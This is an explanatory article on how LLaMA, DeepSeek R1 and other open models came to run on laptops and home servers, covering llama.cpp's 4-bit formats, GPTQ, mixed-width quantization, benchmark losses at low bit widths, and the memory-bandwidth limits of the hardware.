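Much of llama.cpp also existed already, so Gerganov's evening of work consisted largely of adapting tools he had built for other models. He had previously written whisper.cpp, which runs OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on ordinary computers, and ggml, a library that does the underlying arithmetic. According to the notes to *RLLaMA*, another programmer's version of LLaMA, ggml could already run GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, on a processor.

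Compressing the weights was not a new idea either. In August 2022, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues showed in *LLM.int8()* how to run a 175B model with 8-bit arithmetic and no measured loss of quality, and tloen's version of LLaMA relied on their code. Other researchers compressed weights to 3 or 4 bits that year. Gerganov could choose a 4-bit format knowing that similar ones had worked, although his own was untested.

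The last reason is that Meta had deliberately made the models small. Earlier research recommended training a 10B model on 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. This gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running it afterwards. Touvron and colleagues trained their smallest model on a trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter, and found that it was still improving. The longer training cost Meta more, but it let people get the same quality from a smaller model, which needs less hardware. Touvron and colleagues wrote that the 13B model would help "democratize" access because it could run on a single graphics card.

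### What people could run before the leak

Models much larger than LLaMA were already available, and researchers had found ways to run them on less hardware than their developers used. Hugging Face said that running BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, required eight 80 GB A100 cards, which cost about $15,000 each. Dettmers and colleagues halved the memory needed by using 8 bits per parameter, so a 176B model took about 176 GB and could just fit on eight 24 GB gaming cards. A university laboratory could afford that hardware, but a hobbyist probably could not.

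People with only one graphics card could keep most of the model in ordinary memory or on a disk and move it to the card piece by piece. *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on OPT-175B, a Meta model about as large as GPT-3. The test machine had one 16 GB card, 208 GB of memory and a 1.5 TB solid-state drive. DeepSpeed Zero-Inference, a tool from 2022, took about 5,000 seconds to produce 32 tokens, or 156 seconds per token. At that rate, a 400-token answer would take more than 17 hours.

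Sheng and colleagues released their own program, FlexGen, in the same month as the leak. It loads the weights of one layer onto the card and applies them to a large batch of texts before loading the next layer, so that many texts share each transfer, as in a busy data centre. It also compresses the weights to 4 bits, which let all of them fit in the machine's memory instead of on the disk. With 144 texts at once, it generated slightly more than one token a second in total, 100 times as many as the earlier tools. Each text received 32 tokens in about 4,000 seconds, or one every 125 seconds, so a single user would hardly have noticed the improvement. Sheng and colleagues designed FlexGen for jobs such as extracting information from a company's documents, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

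By early March 2023, one person with a well-equipped server could run a model of GPT-3's size overnight, or a small model such as GPT-J at a comfortable speed. But the small open models before LLaMA had not been very good.

### How far "GPT-3 class" was true

Willison described the model on the laptop as "GPT-3 class", and Slashdot ran the headline *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop*. Touvron and colleagues provide the scores needed to check this claim. The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

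| Model | Parameters | MMLU score, % |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 30B | 26.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20B | 33.6 |
| LLaMA | 7B | 35.1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175B | 43.9 |
| LLaMA | 13B | 46.9 |
| LLaMA | 65B | 63.4 |
| OpenAI's code-davinci-002 | not published | 77.4 |

On this exam the 13B model did slightly better than GPT-3 and the 7B model clearly worse. Touvron and colleagues also list scores for seven tests of common-sense reasoning, where the 13B model beat GPT-3 on five and the 7B model on two. Analytics India Magazine wrote that even the smallest version had beaten GPT-3, but it did so only on some tests.

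The phrase "GPT-3 class" is therefore fair for the 13B model that Willison ran on 11 March, but the GPT-3 in these comparisons was the original from 2020, and OpenAI had much stronger models by 2023. The scores also came from the uncompressed weights, and nobody had yet tested the 4-bit copy properly. The phrase was an exaggeration for the 7B model, which ran on the Raspberry Pi and the phones. In an extract that Slashdot published, Ars Technica's reporters said they had tried a 4-bit copy of the 7B model on a MacBook Air and found it "very impressive" for such a machine but not as good as ChatGPT.

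LLaMA differed from ChatGPT in training as well as size. OpenAI had further trained its models on examples of instructions and good responses, but Meta had not done this with the versions that leaked. Those versions only continued text, so, as Presser explained, a user who wanted to learn about relativity had to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence. Willison had not found a way to make the 7B model summarize a text.

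On 13 March, a team at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of the 7B LLaMA further trained on 52,000 instructions and responses. The team generated these examples with one of OpenAI's models for about $500. The training took three hours on eight rented A100 cards and cost less than $100. The team said that Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003, a recent OpenAI model, but based this on its own preliminary evaluation. Willison pointed out that the comparison had probably used the 13 GB version of the model, not the 4 GB one that ran on phones.

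A week earlier Presser had guessed that something like ChatGPT would be running on people's own computers within a year or two. Alpaca fell a little short of that because it was a small model with a simpler kind of training, and Stanford did not release its weights with the announcement. But anyone with the leaked file, the 52,000 examples and $100 could repeat the work. A hobbyist could easily afford to rent the necessary computers for an afternoon, though they were far too expensive to buy.

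Stanford also offered Alpaca to the public through a web page, but took it down on 21 March. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the team as citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. One person could run the same small model at home for the price of the electricity, but running it for everyone was a noticeable expense for a university, which is consistent with Heim's distinction between one user and many.

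### How long software held people back

About a day after the leak, a programmer started on an 8-bit version for gaming cards. After about three days people were running LLaMA on mid-range home computers, and after eight days a program made it easy to run on a laptop. The largest model followed within ten days. This supports Nevo's view that technical knowledge is a small obstacle for someone with the weights, at least when the design is public and skilled strangers can share their work. Most users needed very little skill because they only had to follow others' instructions. The tools also worked for other models. On 16 March Willison noted a report that BLOOMZ-7B1, a small relative of BLOOM, was generating 16 tokens a second on an M1 Pro laptop.

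LLaMA was unusually easy to fit on a home machine, which weakens the episode as evidence that hardware doesn't matter. In Gerganov's format the 65B model took about 41 GB, so a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have taken about 110 GB. No software written that week could have fitted it into the memory of a 64 GB laptop. A computer with 128 GB and the same speed would have produced a token roughly every 1.5 seconds, which is slow but about 100 times as fast as the tools of 2022 ran OPT-175B.

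## Whether a model compressed to four bits or fewer is still the same model

Most people who ran LLaMA at home in March 2023 used weights that llama.cpp had cut from 16 bits each to about 4, and nobody knew how much worse this made the model. Researchers have since tested compressed models on exams, programming problems, long documents and tasks that involve calling other software. At 4 bits, scores usually fall by a point or two, though the loss can be much larger on very long inputs. At 2 bits, ordinary rounding ruins small models and badly damages large ones on hard problems. More careful rounding can lower the number of bits at which this damage begins.

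### Rounding a block of weights

A 4-bit weight can take only 16 different values. No single set of 16 would suit a whole model, because its weights are much larger in some places than in others. llama.cpp's first 4-bit format, Q4_0, therefore divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own scale. *Tensor Encoding Schemes*, in the project's documentation, dates the format to the program's initial release. The steps below follow a May 2023 code change to llama.cpp, *ggml : use F16 instead of F32 in Q4_0, Q4_1, Q8_0*.

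1. Find the weight furthest from zero and divide it by −8. The result is the scale.
2. Divide every weight in the block by the scale and round to the nearest whole number from −8 to 7.
3. Store the scale once, and each whole number in 4 bits.

To run the model, the program multiplies each whole number by the scale, which gives back roughly the original weight.

The table shows the calculation for eight made-up weights instead of 32. The weight furthest from zero is −0.40, so the scale is −0.40 ÷ −8 = 0.05.

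| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.40 | −8 | −8 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −0.06 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| 0.33 | 6.6 | 7 | 0.35 | +0.02 |
| −0.17 | −3.4 | −3 | −0.15 | +0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

The errors in the table average about 0.014, ignoring signs, and the smallest weight has been rounded to zero. But the errors add up to only −0.01, because some are positive and others negative. To produce one number, a model multiplies thousands of weights by inputs and adds the results, so many of the errors cancel in the same way.

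One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its block much less precise. If this block also contained −1.60, the scale would rise to 0.20. The weights 0.07, −0.06 and 0.02 would all become zero, while 0.12 and 0.25 would both become 0.20. Small blocks limit this error to the few weights that share a scale with the large one.

Using fewer bits has a similar effect. With 2 bits there are only four levels, and the same eight weights need a scale of 0.20. The weights 0.12, 0.25 and 0.33 then all become 0.20, and the average error is four times what it was at 4 bits. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the general rule that each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between levels and quadruples the variance of the error, which is its average square.

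### What four bits really cost

The scales take up space too. llama.cpp at first stored each one in 32 bits, so a block took 32 × 4 + 32 = 160 bits, or 5 bits per weight. At that rate 65 billion weights fill about 41 GB, which is the memory the 65B model used in March 2023. In May the project cut the scales to 16 bits, which reduced the total to 144 ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits per weight. The 7B file shrank from 4.0 to 3.5 GB, and the project recorded no change in quality.

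Newer formats group the weights in larger blocks of 256, compress the scales as well, and use different bit widths for different parts of the model. The number in a format's name is therefore only a rough guide to how many bits it uses per weight. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists Llama 2 7B at 3.35 bits per weight in Q2_K and 4.84 in Q4_K_M.

The project measured quality by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a real text:

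perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better. LLaMA-7B's perplexity rose about 4%, from 5.91 at 16 bits to 6.16 in the 4-bit format. The 13B model's rose 2.5%, from 5.25 to 5.39. These small increases make it unlikely that compression was the main reason why text from the first version of llama.cpp became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens.

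The 13B model at 4 bits took up 6.8 GB and predicted text clearly better than the 7B model at 16 bits, which took up 13 GB. This is why home users compress a big model instead of running a small one uncompressed.

### Choosing how to round

Rounding each weight to its nearest level gives the smallest error in that weight, but a user only notices errors in what the model produces. GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced five months before the LLaMA leak, chooses the rounded weights to protect each layer's output. It looks for weights Ŵ that minimise

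‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the layer's original weights and X is a sample of the inputs that reach the layer. After rounding one weight, GPTQ adjusts those it has not yet rounded to make up for the error.

Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs, which are always equal, by weights of 0.12 and 0.07 and adds the results, so its output should be 0.19 times either input. If weights can only be stored as multiples of 0.05, ordinary rounding gives 0.10 and 0.05, and the output is 0.15 times the input. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.10, but then adds the missing 0.02 to the second, making it 0.09, which rounds to 0.10. The output is now 0.20 times the input, which is closer to the correct value even though the second weight is further from its original value than with ordinary rounding.

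Frantar and colleagues tried both methods on Meta's OPT-175B.

| Bits per weight | Ordinary rounding, perplexity | GPTQ, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (uncompressed) | 8.34 | 8.34 |
| 4 | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 | about 7,300 | 8.68 |

Ordinary rounding to 4 bits made the 175B model worse at predicting text than an uncompressed 13B model from the same family, and rounding to 3 bits made it unusable. GPTQ did little damage to the model's predictions at either 4 or 3 bits, and the 3-bit version, at about 63 GB, fitted on a single 80 GB data-centre card.

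This comparison makes ordinary rounding look worse than it was in llama.cpp, because Frantar and colleagues used one scale for a whole row of weights instead of one for every 32. The damage also varied between models. BLOOM, which is almost the same size as OPT-175B, went only from 8.11 to 8.37 with ordinary rounding at 4 bits.

GPTQ needed only 128 short passages of web text as its sample and about four hours on one A100 card to compress a model of GPT-3's size. At the $2 an hour that Presser quoted for renting such a card, someone who had the weights could do this for less than $10.

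### Unsloth's 1.58-bit version of R1

Rounding damages some parts of a model much more than others, so another way to save space is to keep more bits for the sensitive parts and fewer for the rest. Unsloth, a software company run by Daniel and Michael Han, released versions of DeepSeek's R1 compressed with an extreme form of this method on 27 January 2025, a week after the original came out. DeepSeek had published the 671B model at 8 bits per weight, which takes about 670 GB, while Unsloth's smallest version took 131 GB.

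Unsloth's *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* (2025) describes compressing some parts of R1 more than others. The experts that the router chooses between contain about 88% of R1's weights, and most of these weights got about 1.58 bits each. Since log₂ 3 is about 1.58, that allows roughly three possible values per weight, compared with 16 at 4 bits. The first three layers, the attention layers and the shared experts, which the model uses for every token, kept 4 or 6 bits per weight. They make up only a few per cent of the weights, so the extra bits take up little space.

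Unsloth also kept more bits for the down-projection matrix in some of the early experts. Each expert produces two lists of numbers and multiplies them together, which can give very large results. The down-projection then scales these back to a normal size. The model multiplies this matrix by those large numbers, so a small error in it can do a lot of harm.

To test the result, Unsloth asked each version of R1 three times to write a Flappy Bird clone in Python, and marked the programs out of 10 on points such as the colours, the pipes and whether the code ran. It also made versions of similar size in which every layer had about the same number of bits.

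| Mixed widths, size | Score | Equal widths, size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 GB | 6.92 | 133 GB | 0 |
| 158 GB | 9.08 | 149 GB | 1.67 |
| 183 GB | 9.17 | 175 GB | 6.17 |

The 133 GB version wrote no program and endlessly repeated phrases such as "Pygame's". The 131 GB version wrote recognisable games, so how the bits are distributed across the model clearly matters.

The test is much weaker evidence that the 131 GB version is as good as R1. When Wei-Wu asked for benchmark results in *any benchmark results?*, a thread on the model's download page, Unsloth pointed to its Flappy Bird scores, and a reply objected that those were not benchmark results. Unsloth scored 18 programs, all from compressed versions, so the original has no score for comparison. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* also shows that none of the three programs from the 131 GB version ran until someone corrected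 it. Each had a stray piece of text where the code should have set the game's score to zero. Unsloth put the rate of such slips at about one token in 8,000 and suggested a setting that excludes very unlikely tokens. Without that setting, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering could easily make one slip per answer.

Unsloth itself later recommended a larger file for the updated R1 of May 2025. Its *DeepSeek R1 0528 how to run locally* describes a version with about 2.7 bits per weight as the best balance of size and accuracy.

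### DeepSeek's models at four, three and two bits

A team at the Chinese telecoms company China Unicom ran the kind of test that Wei-Wu had asked for. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares compressed copies of R1, V3 and a March 2025 update of V3 with the 8-bit models that DeepSeek and Tencent offered online, using nine tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The models answered each question four times in most of the harder tests, and eight times in the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. The last three columns of the table show how much of its average score each model lost. A dash marks a combination that the team did not try.

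| Version | Size | Bits per weight | R1 | V3 | V3, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, 4-bit | 377 GB | 4.82 | 0.68% | 0 | 1.35% |
| llama.cpp, 3-bit | 298 GB | 3.81 | 1.80% | 0.52% | 1.85% |
| Zhao and colleagues' mixed 3-bit | 281 GB | 3.59 | 0.34% | 0 | 0.30% |
| llama.cpp, 2-bit | 228 GB | 2.91 | – | 8.91% | 14.66% |
| Unsloth's mixed 2-bit | 212 GB | 2.70 | 0.94% | – | – |

Differences of about 1% are too small to show that the mixed 3-bit version is better than the larger 4-bit one, because the AIME has only 30 questions and R1's score on it varied by three to six points between runs. Zhao and colleagues also designed the mixed 3-bit version themselves. The losses with llama.cpp's 2-bit format, however, are far too large to be due to chance.

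Those losses were mostly on hard problems. V3's AIME score dropped from 38 to 15, while its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU dropped only from 88 to 84. Someone who tried the 2-bit version on general-knowledge questions might not notice anything wrong.

Unsloth's 212 GB version of R1 did far better than the 228 GB versions of V3, which suggests that mixed widths work on ordinary tests as well as on Flappy Bird. But Zhao and colleagues tested the two formats on different models, so the comparison isn't clean. They also tested only the largest of Unsloth's four versions of R1, so the Flappy Bird scores are still the only evidence for the 131 GB version, which needed the least hardware.

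These results mean that a buyer needs roughly half as much memory to run R1. Zhao and colleagues put the 4-bit version's total at 568 GB with 32,000 tokens of text, which fits on a standard server with eight 80 GB cards. The 8-bit weights alone are too large for that server. The recommended hardware for V3, as listed by Solaiman and colleagues, has far more memory, with eight H200 cards of 141 GB each.

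### Smaller models

Large models generally withstand compression better than small ones. In Frantar and colleagues' tests, GPTQ at 4 bits raised perplexity by less than 0.5% for OPT-175B and by 13% for the 125-million-parameter OPT.

The same seems to be true of reasoning. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compressed models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, most of which DeepSeek had made by training existing small models on R1's answers. With the best methods, 4-bit weights usually lowered scores by 1% or less, and the smallest model lost 1.36%. They class 3-bit weights as risky, meaning that losses can exceed 3%. Scores fell up to four times as much on competition mathematics as on school arithmetic. Heavy compression could also make small models write longer answers, which take especially long to generate on a slow home machine.

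Kurt ran Llama-3.1-8B in 13 of llama.cpp's formats. Its average score on five tests fell from 69.5 at 16 bits to 65.5 in the smallest 3-bit format. Nearly half of this drop came from school mathematics, where the score fell from 77.6 to 68.3. The score on a test of everyday common sense fell by less than a point. In a slightly larger 3-bit format, the model scored 74.1 in mathematics.

Below 3 bits, small models stop working as assistants that use tools. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, gave three models five small programs they could call and 67 tasks written in Polish, such as looking up a city's weather forecast, converting the temperature and reporting the average.

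| Model | Success at 3 bits | Success at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 11B | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron, 7B | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM, 8B | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three collapsed at the same step, but in different ways. At 2 bits, the 11B model usually made up an answer immediately, while the 7B model generated thousands of tokens without finishing.

Prejzner also found that a badly designed test can make the collapse appear at the wrong bit width. An early version marked a model wrong if it correctly rounded a number halfway through a calculation and so reached a slightly different answer. This made the collapse appear between 4 and 3 bits. It appeared one step lower once Prejzner chose numbers that rounding could not affect.

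### Long inputs

Most of these tests use short questions, but 4-bit models do worse when the input is long. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from the Llama and Qwen families in several 8-bit and 4-bit formats. In some tasks, the models had to find a fact hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of text, and in others they had to judge claims about whole novels.

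At 8 bits, the average performance loss across all tasks was under 1%. At 4 bits, it ranged from 1.8% to 6.9% depending on the method, and it grew with the length of the input. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the worst average loss on the search tasks was 23%. Losses in languages other than English were up to five times as large as in English. Mekala and colleagues suggest that small errors in how the model tracks each token's position may build up over a long text, but they did not test this.

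Models differed much more than the averages suggest. With bitsandbytes NF4, a 4-bit method, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on a search task in 26 languages, while Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size, gained slightly. NF4 is a common default in software for running models on graphics cards, so people may use it without having chosen it. Mekala and colleagues didn't test llama.cpp's formats, so their results don't show how well those would do. The results are still a good reason to test a compressed model on long documents before relying on it for that kind of work.

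### Programming and tool use

An agent, a model that works through a task by calling other programs, can often recover from a mistake, so its final score may stay the same even if it makes many more errors along the way.

A model compressed to 4 bits can score about as well as the original and still behave differently. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models as customer-service agents for a shop and a phone company, with 456 conversations for each model and setting. None of the 4-bit models had a significantly lower final score than its 16-bit original. The 4-bit Gemma-4-31B scored 65.4% on the phone company's tasks, compared with 66.7% for the original. But 38.3% of its calls were to tools it did not have, up from 19.5%.

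The test ends a conversation only after ten failed calls, so the model had many chances to retry. Jang and colleagues rescored the records, counting a conversation as a success only if it had at most two failed calls. By that measure the 4-bit model was 16.7 points behind. Such a limit matters when a wrong call costs money or can't be undone.

The compressed Gemma made almost the same mistakes as the original, but more often. More than 99.8% of its faulty calls named a tool that the 16-bit model had also wrongly tried. Qwen-3.6 rarely made this mistake at 16 bits and hardly changed at 4. Jang and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies weaknesses a model already has. A weakness doesn't always grow much, though. A second Gemma model made the mistake just as often as the first at 16 bits but got only a little worse when compressed.

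In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of change in programming. They gave four coding models 115 competition problems three times each and let them run their code and revise it. At 16 bits, the 7B Qwen model succeeded in 27 of its 345 attempts, 17 of them without running any code first. One 4-bit version succeeded almost as often, in 25 attempts, but always after running the code at least once. This version had apparently lost the ability to get a program right without testing it.

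None of the four models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits, though the 32B model came close, falling from 13.9% to 10.7% with one method. All four solved so few of these problems that the test could easily have missed a moderate loss.

### Models released at four bits

A developer can avoid the problem by preparing a model for low precision before releasing it. In quantization-aware training, the computer rounds the weights each time it uses them but applies its corrections to an unrounded copy, so the model learns weights that still work well after rounding. This takes far more computing than compressing a finished model, but the developer only has to do it once.

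OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025 with its expert weights already in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Like Gerganov's format, it stores one scale for every 32 weights. The model has 117 billion parameters and takes up 63 GB, or about 4.3 bits per weight. As Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) points out, a laptop and a hosting company run the same weights, so published test results apply to both. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the experts in Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to work at 4 bits and published the model's test results at that precision.

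For such models it makes no sense to ask how much a 4-bit copy has lost, because no better version is available. It is also harder to argue that the true minimum hardware is what the 16-bit weights would need. But a model made for 4 bits can't be made smaller at that width, and the largest of them are still too big for most home machines. Hobbyists therefore compress them further, to 2 or 3 bits, where it again makes sense to ask how much has been lost. Unsloth's *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF*, for example, offers a trillion-parameter model in 340 GB, or about 2.7 bits per weight, again with more bits for the important layers.

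People often describe these smaller copies by the original's test results. The Hugging Face article ranks the best models for a 128 GB MacBook Pro and puts DeepSeek V4 Flash first with 47 points and Qwen3.6 27B second with 46. Both scores come from uncompressed models running in data centres. On the laptop, most of V4 Flash's experts are compressed to about 2 bits, while Qwen runs at 4. The article estimates that 4-bit compression typically lowers a score by 1 to 3 points and that V4 Flash loses slightly more, so Qwen may well be the better model on that laptop.

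## DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 on home servers and Macs

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with weights anyone could download. The model has 671 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest LLaMA, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Within two days, people had published instructions for running it on linked Macs. By the start of February, parts lists and speeds were available for home-built servers costing about $2,000 and $6,000. In March, a single desktop Mac generated R1's answers faster than most people read.

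### Two days to public instructions

*Run DeepSeek R1 or V3 with MLX Distributed* (Willison, 2025), posted on 22 January, linked to instructions by Awni Hannun, who develops MLX, Apple's library for running models on Macs. At 4 bits the model needed 450 GB of memory across all the machines, which meant three Mac Studios with M2 Ultra chips and 192 GB each. Willison put their total price at $16,797. At 3 bits the model needed 350 GB, so two Mac Studios would be enough.

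Hannun could work this fast because R1 has the same design as V3, the model DeepSeek had released in December 2024. The models differ in the values of their weights, but because they share a design, a program that runs one can run the other. An error message that a user posted under Hannun's instructions shows MLX running R1 with a file called deepseek_v3.py. EXO Labs had also run V3 on eight Mac minis soon after its release, which means that much of the software for R1 already existed when R1 was released.

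The delay was even shorter when DeepSeek updated V3 on 24 March. Hannun had the new version running on one Mac within hours, as Willison reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324*. Once programmers have software for a model design, getting a new model of that design running takes little longer than downloading and converting its files.

The instructions are dated 22 January, but they don't give a speed for R1. Some users who tried to follow them had trouble. One linked 31 Macs with 16 GB each and got only error messages. Another used two 192 GB Mac Studios, and one of them crashed when its memory filled up. In April a third user used the method to run DeepSeek-V2.5, a smaller model with 236 billion parameters, on two Macs at about 18 tokens a second.

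### The machines and their speeds

The table lists home and small-server runs from the end of 2024 to April 2025. The first run used V3, and the rest used R1. A dash means the person who ran the machine did not give that figure.

| Date | Machine | Price then | Bits per weight | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Eight M4 Pro Mac minis, 512 GB in all | – | 4 | 5.37 |
| 22 January | Three M2 Ultra Mac Studios, 576 GB in all | $16,797 | 4 | – |
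| 28 January | Server with two AMD EPYC processors, 768 GB | $6,000 | 8 | 6–8 |
| 29 January | Server with one EPYC 7702, 512 GB | about $2,000 | 4 | 3.5–4.25 |
| Late January | AmpereOne server, 512 GB | – | 4 | just over 4 |
| Mid-February | Server with one EPYC 7713, 512 GB, and a graphics card | – | 4 | 8.2 |
| By 3 March | Desktop PC with 96 GB and a graphics card | – | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| March | One M3 Ultra Mac Studio, 512 GB | $9,499 | 4 | 17–18 |
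| 3 April | Server with two EPYC 9965s, 1.5 TB | about $35,000–40,000 | 16 | 1.4 |

Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, built the $6,000 server. PC Gamer's *Today I learned I can run my very own DeepSeek R1 chatbot* quotes his posts. The server had no graphics card, and more than half the money, about $3,400, went on 24 memory modules. Carrigan chose a board with two processors because it has 24 memory channels; the processors themselves mattered much less. He estimated that holding the 8-bit weights in graphics memory would have cost more than $100,000.

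The $2,000 server comes from a guide by the website Digital Spaceport, which Vansky's *两千刀自家安装Deepseek满血完全版671B人工智能* reposts in full. The guide's parts list, with prices from 29 January, adds up to $1,930. The processor cost $650, the motherboard $500 and the 512 GB of memory only $400, because all three were older equipment. The guide uses Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with very little setup.

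In *How is Deepseek R1 on a Raspberry Pi?*, Geerling also used Ollama, on a server with a 192-core AmpereOne processor. The speed was about the same as on the $2,000 machine. Geerling gave no exact price for the server but said it costs well under $100,000.

The reviewer Dave2D ran R1 on the M3 Ultra Mac Studio, according to TechRadar's *Apple Mac Studio M3 Ultra workstation can run Deepseek R1 671B*, and AppleInsider gives the speed as 17 to 18 tokens a second. By default, the Mac's graphics processor can use only 384 GB of the 512 GB of memory, so the model would not load until this limit was raised. The speed is probably typical of the machine, because KOCPC described a similar test on 12 March that reached 15.8 tokens a second with the model in llama.cpp's file format and 19.2 in MLX's. With MLX, the Mac was slightly faster than eight A100 data-centre cards serving one user, though the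 cards would have been far ahead with many users.

ServeTheHome's *Running the Deepseek-R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity Alongside Virtualized Workloads* acknowledges that AMD sponsored the 16-bit run and supplied the chips. DeepSeek trained R1 at 8 bits, as a reader commented under the article, so the 16-bit file takes up twice the space without improving the answers. The article nevertheless presents 16 bits as a way to avoid the loss of quality from compression. The machine would have been faster with the 8-bit weights. The price in the table is ServeTheHome's rough estimate, a tenth of what a server with eight data-centre cards cost.

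### How close they came to the speed ceiling

The maximum generation speed is memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. Ollama's 4-bit file for R1 stores 671 billion parameters in 404 GB, or about 0.6 bytes per parameter. The 37 billion parameters active for each token therefore take up about 22 GB, so the M3 Ultra, which reads 819 GB a second, can generate at most about 37 tokens a second.

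The cheap server's processor reads memory over eight channels. With modules rated at 2,400 million transfers a second and 8 bytes per transfer, each channel carries 19.2 GB a second, for a total of 154 GB a second. At 22 GB per token, that allows about 7 tokens a second.

Carrigan's server has to read about 39 GB of its 700 GB of 8-bit weights to generate each token. At 16 bits, it would have to read 74 GB. *High-Bandwidth AMD Server Build for Local LLM Inference* puts the theoretical bandwidth of such a machine at about 920 GB a second.

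| Machine | Bandwidth, GB/s | GB per token | Ceiling, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 Ultra Mac Studio | 819 | 22 | 37 | 17–18 | 46–49% |
| One EPYC 7702 | 154 | 22 | 7 | 3.5–4.25 | 50–61% |
| Two EPYCs, 8-bit | about 920 | 39 | 24 | 6–8 | 25–33% |
| Two EPYC 9965s, 16-bit | over 1,000 | 74 | 14 | 1.4 | 10% |

The machines with one processor reached about half their ceiling, partly because memory never delivers its full rated speed. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *KTransformers*, measured 220 GB a second on an Intel Xeon server processor whose eight memory channels could in theory carry 307. If the EPYC 7702 lost the same share, its realistic ceiling would be about 5 tokens a second, not far above the speed it reached.

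The other main reason is the fixed delay in starting each small step of work, which adds up over R1's 61 layers. In *DeepSeek-R1 671B on ktransformers*, ubergarm (2025) measured the effect on a workstation with a graphics card. The program generated 15 tokens a second when it recorded the card's commands once and replayed them together, but only 9 when it issued them one by one. The slower method added about 45 milliseconds per token, during which the machine did no useful work.

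Digital Spaceport's guide recommends a better processor first, then more memory, and faster memory last. Yet memory rated at 3,200 million transfers a second would raise the cheap server's ceiling by a third, to about 9 tokens a second. The guide's order might still be right if the old processor was too slow to use the bandwidth it had, but the guide contains no test of a better processor or faster memory.

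### Why a second processor helps so little

In a server with two processors, each processor connects directly to half of the memory modules and can read the other half only through a link between the processors. On the Xeon server that Chen and colleagues tested, reading through this link cut the bandwidth from 220 to 125 GB a second. When they ran one layer of V3's experts with an existing program, using both processors instead of one reduced the time by only 16%, from 6.9 to 5.8 milliseconds, although the second processor doubled the theoretical memory bandwidth.

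Carrigan's server needed a change to its startup settings to use all 24 memory channels well. Miron (2025), in *Way to run DeepSeek's 671B AI model without expensive GPUs discovered*, says this doubled memory efficiency. The setting spreads data evenly over all the modules, so about half of what each processor needs is in the other's memory. This uses every channel but sends a lot of traffic over the link between the processors, which probably explains why the server reached only a quarter to a third of its ceiling.

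Setup mistakes reduce speed much more on these machines. When ServeTheHome ran the model on one processor with its weights in the other's memory, the speed fell to about 0.1 tokens a second. The table's figure of 1.4 is for Ollama's default settings. Changing two settings raised the speed to about 1.9, and further adjustment brought it to 2.0 or 2.1.

Better software can avoid most of the traffic between processors. Chen and colleagues split every expert in two and stored one half in each processor's own memory. The two processors then work on the same expert at once and exchange only their results. This made generation up to 1.63 times as fast as treating the server's memory as a single pool.

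### What the mixture-of-experts design contributed

EXO Labs ran three models at 4 bits on the same eight Mac minis, so we can separate the effect of the model's design from that of the hardware.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Tokens per second | Seconds to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 37B | 5.37 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 405B | 0.88 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 70B | 3.89 | 3.1 |

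V3 is much larger than Llama 405B but generated text six times as fast. It also began its answer in a tenth of the time, about as expected, since it does about an eleventh of the arithmetic for each token. Generation sped up by less than elevenfold because some delays, such as starting calculations and passing data between machines, don't shrink with the number of active parameters.

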